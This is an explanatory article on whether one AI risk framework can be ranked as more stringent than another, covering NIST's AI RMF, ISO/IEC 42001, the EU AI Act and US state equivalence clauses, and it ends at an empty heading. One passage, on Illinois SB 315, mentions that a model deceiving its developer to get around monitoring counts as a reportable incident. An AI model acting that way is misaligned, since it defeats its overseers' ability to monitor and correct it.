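# Can one AI risk framework be ranked as more stringent than another?

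## What AI risk frameworks are and what stringency means

An AI risk framework is a document that sets out how an organization should identify, assess, reduce and govern the risks of its AI systems. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies write them, and many companies follow one before any law requires it. Several AI laws and bills let a company meet their requirements by following an outside framework that is equivalent to those requirements or more stringent.

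Suppose a lender uses an AI system to score loan applicants and manages its risks under framework A, while the law names framework B. Someone, perhaps a regulator or a judge, must decide whether A is at least as stringent as B. If it is, the lender can carry on as before; otherwise it may have to build a second compliance program or do without a legal protection it had counted on. The difficulty of the decision depends on what such frameworks contain and what "stringent" means.

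### Four kinds of framework

The usual American reference is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary guidance for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It has four functions: Govern (policies, responsibilities and culture), Map (the setting in which a system will operate and the harms that could follow), Measure (testing and tracking the risks) and Manage (deciding which risks to treat, and how). Each function has categories and subcategories, but NIST warns that they are not a checklist, and some organizations may choose only some of them. The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the level of risk an organization will accept. One subcategory of Map calls for organizations to determine and document their own.

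ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It is a management-system standard, so it covers the policies, objectives and processes by which an organization runs its AI work, as ISO 9001 does for quality. Adoption is voluntary, and an accredited body can audit an organization and certify it. According to Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a certificate typically lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year, and the standard's Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that keep a risk in check or change it. Under the standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the organization sets its own AI objectives and decides the scope of its management system. It may leave out Annex A controls if it documents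 its reasons, and it may add others, so two certified companies can run quite different sets of controls.

The EU AI Act is binding law. Its heaviest requirements fall on high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in certain regulated products and stand-alone uses on a list that includes employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and must run a risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the risk management provision that includes the 2026 amendments, lists the steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, evaluates them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, and tests the system before it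 reaches the market. The remaining risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" and does not specify who decides, so the provider makes the first judgment because it runs the risk management system.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

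Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. These include the tests and safeguards each company intends to apply as its models improve. Many are if-then commitments, under which the company will add certain protections if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models after they could not rule out through testing that the models might help someone create biological weapons. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, a review of the research with advisers from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. In February 2026, most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had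 begun to write some of the practices into law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

These documents have different subjects. Dhiman points out that the EU Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, NIST's guidance concerns managing risk over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organization. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, not that a particular credit-scoring model meets the Act.

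### Process-based and outcome requirements

Imagine two rules for a factory. The first reads "emit no more than 10 units"; the second, "have a plan for reducing emissions". The first is an outcome requirement: it states a result and leaves the factory free to reach it by any means. The second is a process-based requirement, a duty to plan, assess, document or review, which leaves the level of risk or harm to the organization. (Scholars of regulation call this kind management-based.)

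A factory that emits 100 units and has a plan to cut that to 90 breaks the first rule but satisfies the second, while a factory that emits 5 units and has never written a plan satisfies the first but breaks the second.

Outcome requirements of the same type are easy to rank. A limit of 8 units is stricter than a limit of 10 because every factory that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one, and some factories meet only the higher. Planning rules can be harder to rank. If one rule requires a yearly review of the plan and another requires an outside engineer's signature, a factory can meet either without meeting the other, and neither rule provides a number from which to calculate the factory's emissions.

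Most requirements in AI risk frameworks concern planning. ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest example. ISO/IEC define effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, and the organization makes those plans itself. A company that meets modest aims is therefore more effective by this definition than one that falls a little short of ambitious aims, even if the second company's systems do less harm.

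Article 9 of the EU Act is closer to an outcome requirement. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development, and test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The article does not set those thresholds, but requires them to suit the system's purpose. Frontier safety frameworks may also contain thresholds, which the company chooses.

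The word "outcome" can mislead here. Dhiman calls the NIST framework "outcome-based rather than prescriptive", and NIST itself uses "outcomes" for the contents of its categories. These outcomes are states of the organization, such as having documented its risk tolerances or trained its staff. In the stricter sense, an outcome requirement concerns a system's effects, such as how many people it injures or how often it wrongly turns down a loan.

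Few AI requirements set a numerical limit, such as "no more than 10 units", partly because AI risk is hard to measure. NIST notes a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure it, and adds that companies can game or oversimplify a metric. Laboratory results may differ from results in actual use, and the risk may change as the system changes. To set a numerical limit for a hiring tool or a chatbot, a legislator would first need a unit for measuring its risk.

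### Five senses of stringency

Stringency is how much a framework requires of those who follow it. The word can refer to at least five different things, and people who compare frameworks often mix them up.

One framework can be more stringent than another because it covers more risks. NIST's guidance covers harms to individuals, groups, organizations, society and the environment. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Frontier safety frameworks cover a small set of catastrophic risks. A framework's coverage can also shrink while its procedures stay just as strict. This would happen to NIST's framework if NIST removed references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the White House asked it to do in July 2025.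 A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) records the request, and the revision is still in progress.

Frameworks also differ in how much they require for each risk. One might require a developer to consider whether the system might discriminate, while another might require testing for discrimination before every release and forbid release if error rates differ by more than two percentage points. Both cover the same risk, but a developer could meet the first requirement in an afternoon's meeting, whereas the second could delay a product for months.

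A third sense of stringency is how binding the wording is. Drafters of standards and laws use "shall" for a duty, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Both ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 9 of the EU Act use "shall" repeatedly. In the Act it marks a legal duty for providers, while in ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary, it marks a condition of certification. NIST mostly avoids these words by writing its subcategories as descriptions of an organization that already does what the framework recommends.

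A fourth sense of stringency is how strictly the requirements are checked and enforced. Nobody certifies compliance with NIST's framework. Outside auditors check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC (2025), governs those auditors, including how they calculate the time an audit should take. National authorities enforce the EU Act with penalties, but its high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. So for now, a bank in Frankfurt with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate faces more outside scrutiny under the voluntary standard than under the high-risk chapter of the binding law.

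The last sense of stringency is how much harm a framework prevents. A legislature presumably cares about this most, but there is the least evidence about it. NIST left evaluating its framework's effectiveness to future work, including how to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues found that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between uses.

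A framework can be more stringent than another in some of these senses and less stringent in others. In an invented example, two frameworks apply to software that screens job applicants. Under Framework A, companies "should consider" twenty risks, from discrimination to data leaks, and keep a note of their conclusions, but nobody inspects the notes. Framework B covers only the unfair rejection of women. Companies "shall" test for it before each release and correct what they find, and an outside auditor repeats the tests. A covers more risks, while B goes deeper, uses more binding language and has stricter checks.

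Either framework could prevent more harm. Suppose that without any framework the software would cause 100 harms a year, of which 30 are unfair rejections of women and 70 are of other kinds. If B prevents four fifths of the unfair rejections of women, which are the harms it covers, it prevents 24 harms. If A leads companies to prevent some fraction *p* of all harms, it prevents 100*p*, which is more than B prevents only if *p* is above 0.24. The wording of A doesn't determine *p*, which depends on whether companies that write notes about risks then act on them.

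A reader can compare the coverage, depth and wording of frameworks from the documents alone. Comparing enforcement requires knowing about auditors, budgets and authorities, and comparing effects on harm requires evidence about results. A statute that uses the term "more stringent" without defining it does not specify which of these to compare.

### How a framework acquires legal force

Of the frameworks described above, only the EU Act is binding by itself. A legislature or agency can make the others binding through incorporation by reference, which gives an outside document legal force by citing it in a law or rule instead of copying it out. Standards bodies also incorporate their own documents into one another by reference. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 cites ISO/IEC 22989:2022, a standard on AI concepts and terms, so that material from it becomes part of ISO/IEC 42001's requirements. Under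 ISO/IEC rules, a dated reference covers only the edition cited, while an undated reference covers the latest edition and any amendments.

When a law cites an AI framework, the version matters a good deal. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is being revised. A statute tied to version 1.0 and one tied to the latest version could soon require different things, though both cite "the NIST framework".

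The effect of a citation also depends on its legal consequences. If the reference is mandatory, a company that doesn't follow the cited document's requirements breaks the law. If the lender's statute made framework B mandatory, the lender could keep A only if the statute also allowed equivalent frameworks.

A safe harbor is gentler because it protects companies that follow a named framework without making it an offense not to follow it. Companies that don't follow it must defend themselves some other way. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, contained a safe harbor. Dhiman notes that it recognized the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defense, an argument that can clear a company even if the accusation against it is otherwise sound. The EU's harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request,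 work similarly. Under the AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*), a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is optional in law, but few companies may be willing to go without that protection. The European Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", and it wanted to delay the high-risk rules because the standards were late.

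The weakest form is a duty merely to consider a framework or to disclose which one a company uses. A company can meet a duty to consider by reading the framework and deciding, for reasons it can state, not to follow it. A duty to disclose is even weaker, since the company complies by truthfully naming its framework, however undemanding that framework is. Under either duty, it makes almost no difference whether A is as stringent as B. It matters much more under a mandatory reference or a safe harbor, because a mistaken finding that A is as stringent as B lets the lender replace stricter duties with looser ones and may leave a wrongly rejected applicant without a claim.

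## Laws that require frameworks to be compared

Colorado was the first American state to build outside AI frameworks into a statute, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, and several later bills follow its pattern. The statute was the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), better known as SB 24-205 or the Colorado AI Act. It concerned high-risk AI systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about people's loans, jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It aimed to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system.

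### The Colorado clauses

The Act used outside frameworks in two ways. The first applied to deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems, such as the lender described earlier. A deployer had to run a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" the deployer's size, the nature of its AI systems, the sensitivity of its data and the guidance in an outside framework. That framework could be the latest version of NIST's, or ISO/IEC 42001, or another nationally or internationally recognized one "if the standards are substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act's requirements. The attorney general could designate others.

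This duty allowed a program to depart from NIST's guidance for a good reason, as long as the program was reasonable in light of that guidance. Fryc describes it as a duty to have a program that aligns with one of the frameworks, which makes it sound stricter than it was. A deployer that met all its duties under the Act still gained a considerable advantage, a presumption of reasonable care that the attorney general would have had to rebut.

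The other role was in an affirmative defense against a lawsuit by the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act. To use this defense, a company had to follow an acceptable framework. It also had to have discovered the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and corrected it. The list of acceptable frameworks was nearly the same as for the risk program, which accepted either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. But the defense listed these two as a single item joined by "and", so a company needed both.

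A lender that followed only NIST's framework could therefore have had an acceptable program but not qualified for the defense. It probably couldn't have relied on the clause for "another" recognized framework, since that word seems to exclude the two already named. A company that followed an obscure but demanding foreign framework might have had a better chance of qualifying. It is also unclear what compliance with NIST's framework would have meant in court, because NIST warns that its categories are not a checklist.

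Colorado measured any framework the Act did not name against the Act's own duties, not against NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It exempted those two from the stringency test by naming them, whether or not they matched the Act's duties. Suppose a foreign framework was as demanding as the two combined, but all three fell short of the Act. A company could claim the defense by following the named pair but not by following the foreign framework.

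The exemption is clearer in the defense than in the risk-program clause. The risk-program clause puts every framework in one sentence, and a determined lawyer could argue that the condition at the end applies to all of them. The defense puts the unnamed frameworks in a separate paragraph, and the condition appears only there. That layout supports reading the risk-program clause the same way.

A Colorado statute against discrimination used the latest version of NIST's framework as its benchmark. The White House has requested the removal of the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, which would have changed the statute's benchmark automatically, without a vote by Colorado's legislators.

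The test would have been hard to apply to a framework the Act did not name, because the Act defined neither "substantially equivalent" nor "more stringent". Among other things, the Act required yearly impact assessments, notice to consumers, an explanation of adverse decisions, a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Another framework might have required much more testing but given rejected applicants no appeal, and the Act did not specify whether to compare the two documents duty by duty or as a whole. The company had to show the attorney general that it qualified.

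The Colorado General Assembly used the same test elsewhere in the Act, for companies that complied with standards set by federal agencies and for banks and credit unions. The most precise version was the bank clause, which treated a bank as fully compliant if regulators examined it under AI guidance or regulations that were substantially equivalent to the Act or more stringent. However strict they were on other points, those rules had to require banks to audit regularly for compliance with antidiscrimination law and to mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

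Other provisions used looser comparisons or none. A company could use an impact assessment it had completed under another law if the assessment was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". Insurers qualified just by being covered by Colorado's own insurance rules on the subject.

Nobody ever had to apply the stringency test, because Colorado repealed the Act before its duties took effect. The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026. A state working group then proposed revisions that dropped the references to outside standards, as Fryc notes. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which has no framework defense. No court therefore had occasion to decide what "more stringent" means in the clause that other drafters copied, or whether a framework was stringent enough. The attorney general could have designated frameworks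 in advance, but does not appear to have done so.

### Section 17 of the Illinois Act

Two months later, Illinois enacted a law on a different subject that also includes a comparison. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as incidents in which a model helps someone build a biological weapon and more than 50 people die. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a frontier safety framework and to hire independent auditors every year.

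Section 17 lets a developer comply with the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must first designate the document, in consultation with the attorney general. Only federal documents are eligible under this section, so an ISO standard or a European code cannot qualify, however strict it is.

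The federal document must contain requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the Act's, but it need not require reports to Illinois. This part of the comparison is easier because the Act sets deadlines in hours. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A federal deadline of 48 hours instead of 72 would be stricter.

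But the Act also defines what counts as an incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A federal rule with a 48-hour deadline that covered only deaths and injuries would be stricter on time but weaker on coverage. The agency would have to decide how much each difference mattered.

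The Act's clause on catastrophic risk omits the words "or stricter". It requires the federal document to be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate" that risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act. Morrison Foerster's summary applies "or stricter" to catastrophic risk as well, and the agency may read the clause the same way.

The omission could matter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI firms. Illinois relies mainly on published frameworks, reports and audits. A federal power to block releases would presumably be stricter, but it would also mitigate the risk differently, and an official who read section 17 literally could conclude that the two were not substantially equivalent. The word "intended" supports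 the opposite conclusion, because it refers to the federal document's aim rather than its results.

"Stricter" would also be hardest to apply to this condition. The Act lets developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it sets no fixed level of risk to measure a federal rule against. The Illinois General Assembly required only substantial equivalence, so the agency does not have to rank methods, but it must still decide when two methods are close enough.

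Under the last condition, the federal document must require independent third-party audits under rules substantially equivalent to the Illinois rules or stricter. The Illinois rules are fairly concrete, so an official can look for each of them in a federal text. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

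Section 17 requires federal audits to cover both the assessment of catastrophic risks and the reporting of critical safety incidents. The Illinois audit covers compliance with the part of the Act on frontier safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate part. A federal law may therefore need to go further on audits than the Illinois law it substitutes for.

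Once the agency has designated a federal document, a developer can declare that it intends to follow it. The state then deems the developer to comply with the Act to the extent that it follows the document, and any failure to follow the document violates the Act. A developer that makes this declaration can therefore face Illinois penalties for not following federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

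The scope of the exemption is less certain. Section 17 refers to compliance with "this Act", which also contains whistleblower protections and a duty to disclose ownership and pay fees. None of the conditions requires the federal document to contain anything similar. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as covering only the "corresponding requirements", and the phrase "to the extent" gives that reading some support. If the clause instead covers the whole Act, a developer could be exempt from duties that nobody had compared, because the comparison covers only incident reports, risk management and audits.

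### California and New York

Section 17 closely resembles provisions in two earlier state laws. One is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The other is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

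Both states apply the stringency test only to incident reporting. A federal document qualifies if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate" catastrophic risk. Neither state specifies how it must do so or requires it to provide for audits. According to Cooley, New York's original law required developers to undergo yearly audits, but the 2026 amendments removed that requirement.

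The benefit is correspondingly smaller. In California, a developer that follows a designated federal document complies with the section on incident reporting, but must still publish its frontier safety framework and transparency reports. New York limits the benefit to the duty to report incidents and requires the developer to send the state copies of its federal reports at the same time. In these two states, the comparison has roughly the same scope as the exemption, which may not be true in Illinois.

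The tests are worded almost identically, but they can give different answers because each state compares the federal rule with its own requirements. California normally allows 15 days for an incident report, whereas New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A federal rule that allowed seven days and otherwise matched the state laws would be stricter than California's and looser than the other two. California could designate it, but New York and Illinois could do so only if an official judged seven days substantially equivalent to 72 hours.

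Officials in California and New York "may" make a designation by regulation, while the Illinois agency "shall" make one on its website. The Illinois duty is puzzling if no federal document meets the conditions, because the agency would have nothing to designate. If a federal agency loosened its rules so that they no longer met the conditions, California and New York would have to revoke the designation, which would end the exemption. Illinois requires its agency to issue updated guidance, but its text mentions only the developer's own withdrawal as ending the exemption. Even so, a court would probably not let a developer rely indefinitely on a federal rule that had become weaker.

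As of early December 2026, none of the three states appears to have designated a federal document. Two of the laws are not yet in effect, and the states have little to designate because Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The Senate draft that Stan describes might not lead any state to use these clauses, because it would override state AI laws, and a state law that no longer applied would not need a federal substitute.

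### Clauses that use another test

Several other laws and bills refer to outside frameworks without requiring them to be as strict as the statute. The simplest is Texas's 2025 AI law, HB 149, in force since January 2026, which provides an affirmative defense for companies that comply with NIST's framework or another nationally or internationally recognized one. Fryc lists no stringency condition for this defense. Recognition is easier to establish than strictness, but the two may have little to do with each other. A framework that many governments and companies endorse because it requires little of them would still be recognized.

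Washington's HB 2157 would also have required a comparison, but with a different benchmark. In Fryc's account, the bill presumes that a developer or deployer conforms to the law if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It also gives deployers a rebuttable presumption for following either of these or another standard of "similar rigor". An official would therefore compare one framework with another, and these are at least documents of roughly the same kind. But NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 differ, so a third standard might be similar in rigor to one and not the other. "Similar" may also allow a standard slightly weaker than both. The bill was still a proposal when Fryc wrote, before the Colorado repeal, and does not appear to have become law.

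New York's S 1169, another proposal in Fryc's survey, would require companies to adopt a risk management policy that conforms to NIST's framework or to a standard designated by the state's attorney general. Companies would know in advance which standards counted, so they would not have to prove equivalence after the attorney general accused them of a violation. Fryc notes that most of the other bills do not settle who decides which standards qualify. S 1169 does not appear to have become law either.

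Illinois legislators also had a bill that would have settled the main comparison in the statute itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death of 100 people in a chemical weapon attack, if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a protocol substantially similar to the one in the bill could meet these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. It could also meet them by entering an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

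Illinois bill SB 3444 would have accepted the EU code by name, so no official would have had to find it equivalent to Illinois law. The bill would also have accepted other states' frameworks if they were "substantially similar". It would have stopped applying entirely if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements", even if these were weaker. SB 3444 does not appear to have passed. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has the audit requirement and the more detailed test in section 17.

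Montana requires still less. According to Fryc, its SB 212, enacted in 2025, requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. Alongside their federal equivalence clauses, California and New York have a similarly light requirement that large developers publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their frontier safety frameworks.

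The EU AI Act can require a provider to compare its technical solutions with rules set by the European Commission. Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt these rules, called common specifications, if suitable harmonised standards are not available. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply. A provider that does not must justify that its solutions meet the Act's requirements to a level "at least equivalent" to the specifications. This does not require ranking two whole frameworks. If a specification contained a measurable limit, such as a maximum error rate, the provider could answer with test results. If it required only a documented process, the provider would face much the same difficulty as a company in Colorado. Article 41 is law, but the high-risk duties that such specifications would support do not apply yet.

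A company may also benefit from following a framework even when no statute mentions one. Fryc points out that American courts often admit industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, and that most states consider them in product liability cases. The judge or jury in such a case decides whether the company acted reasonably, and doesn't need to find that one framework is as strict as another. Following a standard doesn't always show that the company acted reasonably. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), one of Fryc's examples from the law on punitive damages, the manufacturer had met industry standards but had resisted safer designs for economic reasons.

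The table lists the main clauses and their status in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Yardstick | Test | Legal effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed) | The Act's requirements | Substantially equivalent or more stringent; NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 exempt | Part of an affirmative defense; a factor in judging the risk program | Attorney general, then a court |
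| Illinois SB 315 (effective January 2027) | The Act's rules on incidents, catastrophic risk and audits | Equivalent or stricter for incidents and audits; equivalent for catastrophic risk | Deemed compliance with the Act | State emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The Act's incident-reporting rules | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Deemed compliance with the reporting section | Office of Emergency Services |
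| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | The Act's incident-reporting rules | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Deemed compliance with the duty to report incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Texas HB 149 (in force) | None | Nationally or internationally recognized | Affirmative defense | A court |
| Washington HB 2157 (apparently not enacted) | NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 | Similar rigor | Rebuttable presumption | Not specified |
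| New York S 1169 (apparently not enacted) | None | NIST's framework or a designated standard | Meets the duty to have a risk policy | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 3444 (apparently not enacted) | The bill's safety protocol | Substantially similar protocol, plus the EU code or a federal agreement | Shield from liability for critical harms | Legislature for the EU code; otherwise not specified |
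| Montana SB 212 (enacted) | None | Consider outside standards | Meets the duty to have a risk framework | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 41 (high-risk duties postponed) | Common specifications | At least equivalent | Another way to show compliance | The provider, subject to official review |

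## Comparing frameworks requirement by requirement

The strictest way to compare two frameworks is to look for an organization that could comply with one and still violate the other. Framework A is at least as stringent as framework B if every organization that complies with A also complies with B.

Let C(A) be the set of organizations that comply with A. Then A is at least as stringent as B when C(A) ⊆ C(B), meaning that every organization that complies with A also complies with B. A is more stringent than B if, in addition, some organization complies with B but not with A. A rule that requires an audit every six months is more stringent in this sense than one that requires an annual audit, because every company that meets the first rule also meets the second, and some companies meet only the second.

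An official who accepted A in place of B on this basis would not give up any of B's requirements. The definition is therefore a natural reading of "more stringent" in a clause like Colorado's, though the legislature never adopted this or any other definition.

The sets must include possible organizations as well as existing ones. Suppose only three companies follow A, and all three happen to follow B too. If only existing companies counted, A would be at least as stringent as B until a fourth company followed A but not B. The definition also makes a framework that contradicts itself at least as stringent as any other framework, because nobody can comply with it, so its set is empty, and the empty set lies inside every other set. An official should therefore check that a framework is possible to follow before comparing it with others.

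### Ranked and incomparable pairs

Mathematicians call this relation a partial order. If A is at least as stringent as B, and B is at least as stringent as C, then A is at least as stringent as C. If two frameworks are each at least as stringent as the other, the same organizations comply with both, and the frameworks count as equal even if their wording differs. The order is partial because some pairs of frameworks can't be ranked.

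Suppose framework A requires a yearly audit and publication of the results, while framework B requires two audits a year but no publication. A company that audits once and publishes the results complies only with A, while one that audits twice and keeps the results private complies only with B. Neither set of compliant companies contains the other, so A and B are incomparable.

Incomparable frameworks are not equally stringent. Suppose the drafters of A shorten its publication deadline from 60 days to 30. If the old A had been as stringent as B, the new A would be more stringent than B. But a company that audits once a year and publishes within a week complies with the new A and still breaks B, so the two frameworks remain incomparable. A judge who called them "substantially equivalent" would be weighing publication against audits, which the definition gives no way to do.

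In practice, an assessor compares two frameworks one requirement at a time. Framework A dominates framework B if it is at least as demanding on every requirement and more demanding on at least one. If A dominates B, every organization that complies with A also complies with B. The converse can fail because two frameworks may secure the same thing through different requirements. Suppose B requires a log of every decision, and A has no such requirement but makes an outside reviewer sign a record of every decision. An assessor looking for a logging requirement in A would find none, even though every organization that follows A has such a log.

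Dominance becomes rare as frameworks grow longer. Suppose two frameworks differ on *n* points, each is equally likely to be stricter on any given point, and the points are independent. The chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^*n*. This is one half for two points, 1 in 32 for six points, and about 1 in 137 billion for 38 points, the number of controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Cautious drafters tend to be cautious throughout, so real requirements are not independent and the true chance is higher. But when two long documents have different drafters, each will usually be stricter than the other on at least one point.

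If two frameworks can't be ranked by stringency, a company can follow both. The combination is at least as stringent as either one, but the company has to run two compliance programs.

### What a ranking says about risk

Two lenders that use AI to score applicants might accept different yearly chances that their systems will cause serious harm, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Among a thousand lenders with the first level of risk, about one would cause serious harm each year, compared with about one each century at the second level.

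Suppose framework Q requires a lender to choose its own risk tolerance, write it down and keep its risk within it. Both lenders can comply with Q. Framework P has the same requirements and also requires an outside auditor's signature, so P is more stringent than Q by the formal definition. If only the first lender gets the signature, it meets the more stringent framework while running a hundred times the risk of the second lender, which meets only Q.

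The ranking guarantees only that the worst risk possible under P cannot exceed the worst possible under Q, because every organization that complies with P also complies with Q. This guarantee is useful for emission limits, which cap the worst case directly, but it is of almost no use for P and Q because neither framework sets a maximum for the tolerance a lender may choose. The guarantee also doesn't cover average risk, which depends on which lenders adopt each framework and what tolerances they choose.

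A defender of P could reply that a lender would be embarrassed to show an auditor a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, and would choose a lower one. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how lenders behave, which nobody can check by comparing the two documents.

Most AI frameworks let the organization set the tolerance or the objectives, so they are closer to P and Q than to an emission limit. An assessor could prove that one framework was more stringent than another without knowing which would better protect borrowers.

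### Colorado's duties as a worked example

Colorado's repealed 2024 Act is a useful basis for comparison because it gave deployers a list of fairly specific duties. A deployer had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days after any modification, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The signed text of *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) did not count as modifications some changes that a system makes by continuing to learn, if the deployer had planned for them in its initial assessment and the technical documentation included them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, noted that an appeal against an adverse decision had to include human review only "if feasible".

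The table checks NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 against the main duties.

| Colorado's duty on deployers | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management policy and program | Yes, under Govern | Yes, this is the standard's main subject |
| Impact assessment every year and after modifications | In part: organizations document likely impacts but choose the timing | In part: organizations assess impacts at intervals they plan themselves and when significant changes are proposed |
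| Yearly review of each system for discrimination | In part: organizations evaluate fairness and bias, with no fixed interval | In part: internal audits and management reviews cover the management system |
| Notice to consumers that AI is in use | No specific duty | No specific duty; some controls concern information for users and other interested parties |
| Reasons, correction of data and appeal | In part: people can appeal outcomes, but there is no right to correct data | No; a control provides a way to report adverse impacts |
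| Report of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | No; organizations tell affected communities and others about incidents | No; a control calls for a plan to tell users about incidents |

On a strict comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are not at least as stringent as the Act, even when combined. Suppose a lender holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows every NIST subcategory. It discovers that its model has been unlawfully turning down older applicants, corrects the model and tells the people affected, but never tells the attorney general. The lender complies with both frameworks but breaks the Act. On this reading, the two frameworks would have failed the test from which Colorado exempted them.

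The Act was not more stringent than ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, either. A deployer could have met all its duties under the Act without the internal management-system audits that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and the Act had no equivalent to the NIST framework's coverage of environmental harm. Each framework was therefore incomparable with the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to take their legal obligations into account, but this does not make the duty to report a requirement of the standard. If it did, a framework consisting only of "obey the law" would be as stringent as every statute, and the test would exclude almost nothing. An organization could also take its obligations into account by working out which reports the law requires, without sending them.

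"Substantially equivalent" would have given the lender more room to argue. A judge might have decided that a risk framework governs a company's internal work, and set aside the duties to consumers and the attorney general. ISO/IEC 42001 would then have had a fair chance of meeting the three remaining duties, since its main shortfall is that it doesn't set a fixed yearly schedule. The case for NIST's framework would have been weaker because organizations may adopt only some of it. But the clause referred to the Act's requirements in general, so a judge would have needed a reason to ignore half of them.

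The mismatch would have done more harm in the affirmative defense, where following the framework helped to excuse a violation, than in the risk-program clause. A lender that built its risk program on ISO/IEC 42001 still had to send notices, hear appeals and report discrimination, because those were separate duties.

### Crosswalks and different aims

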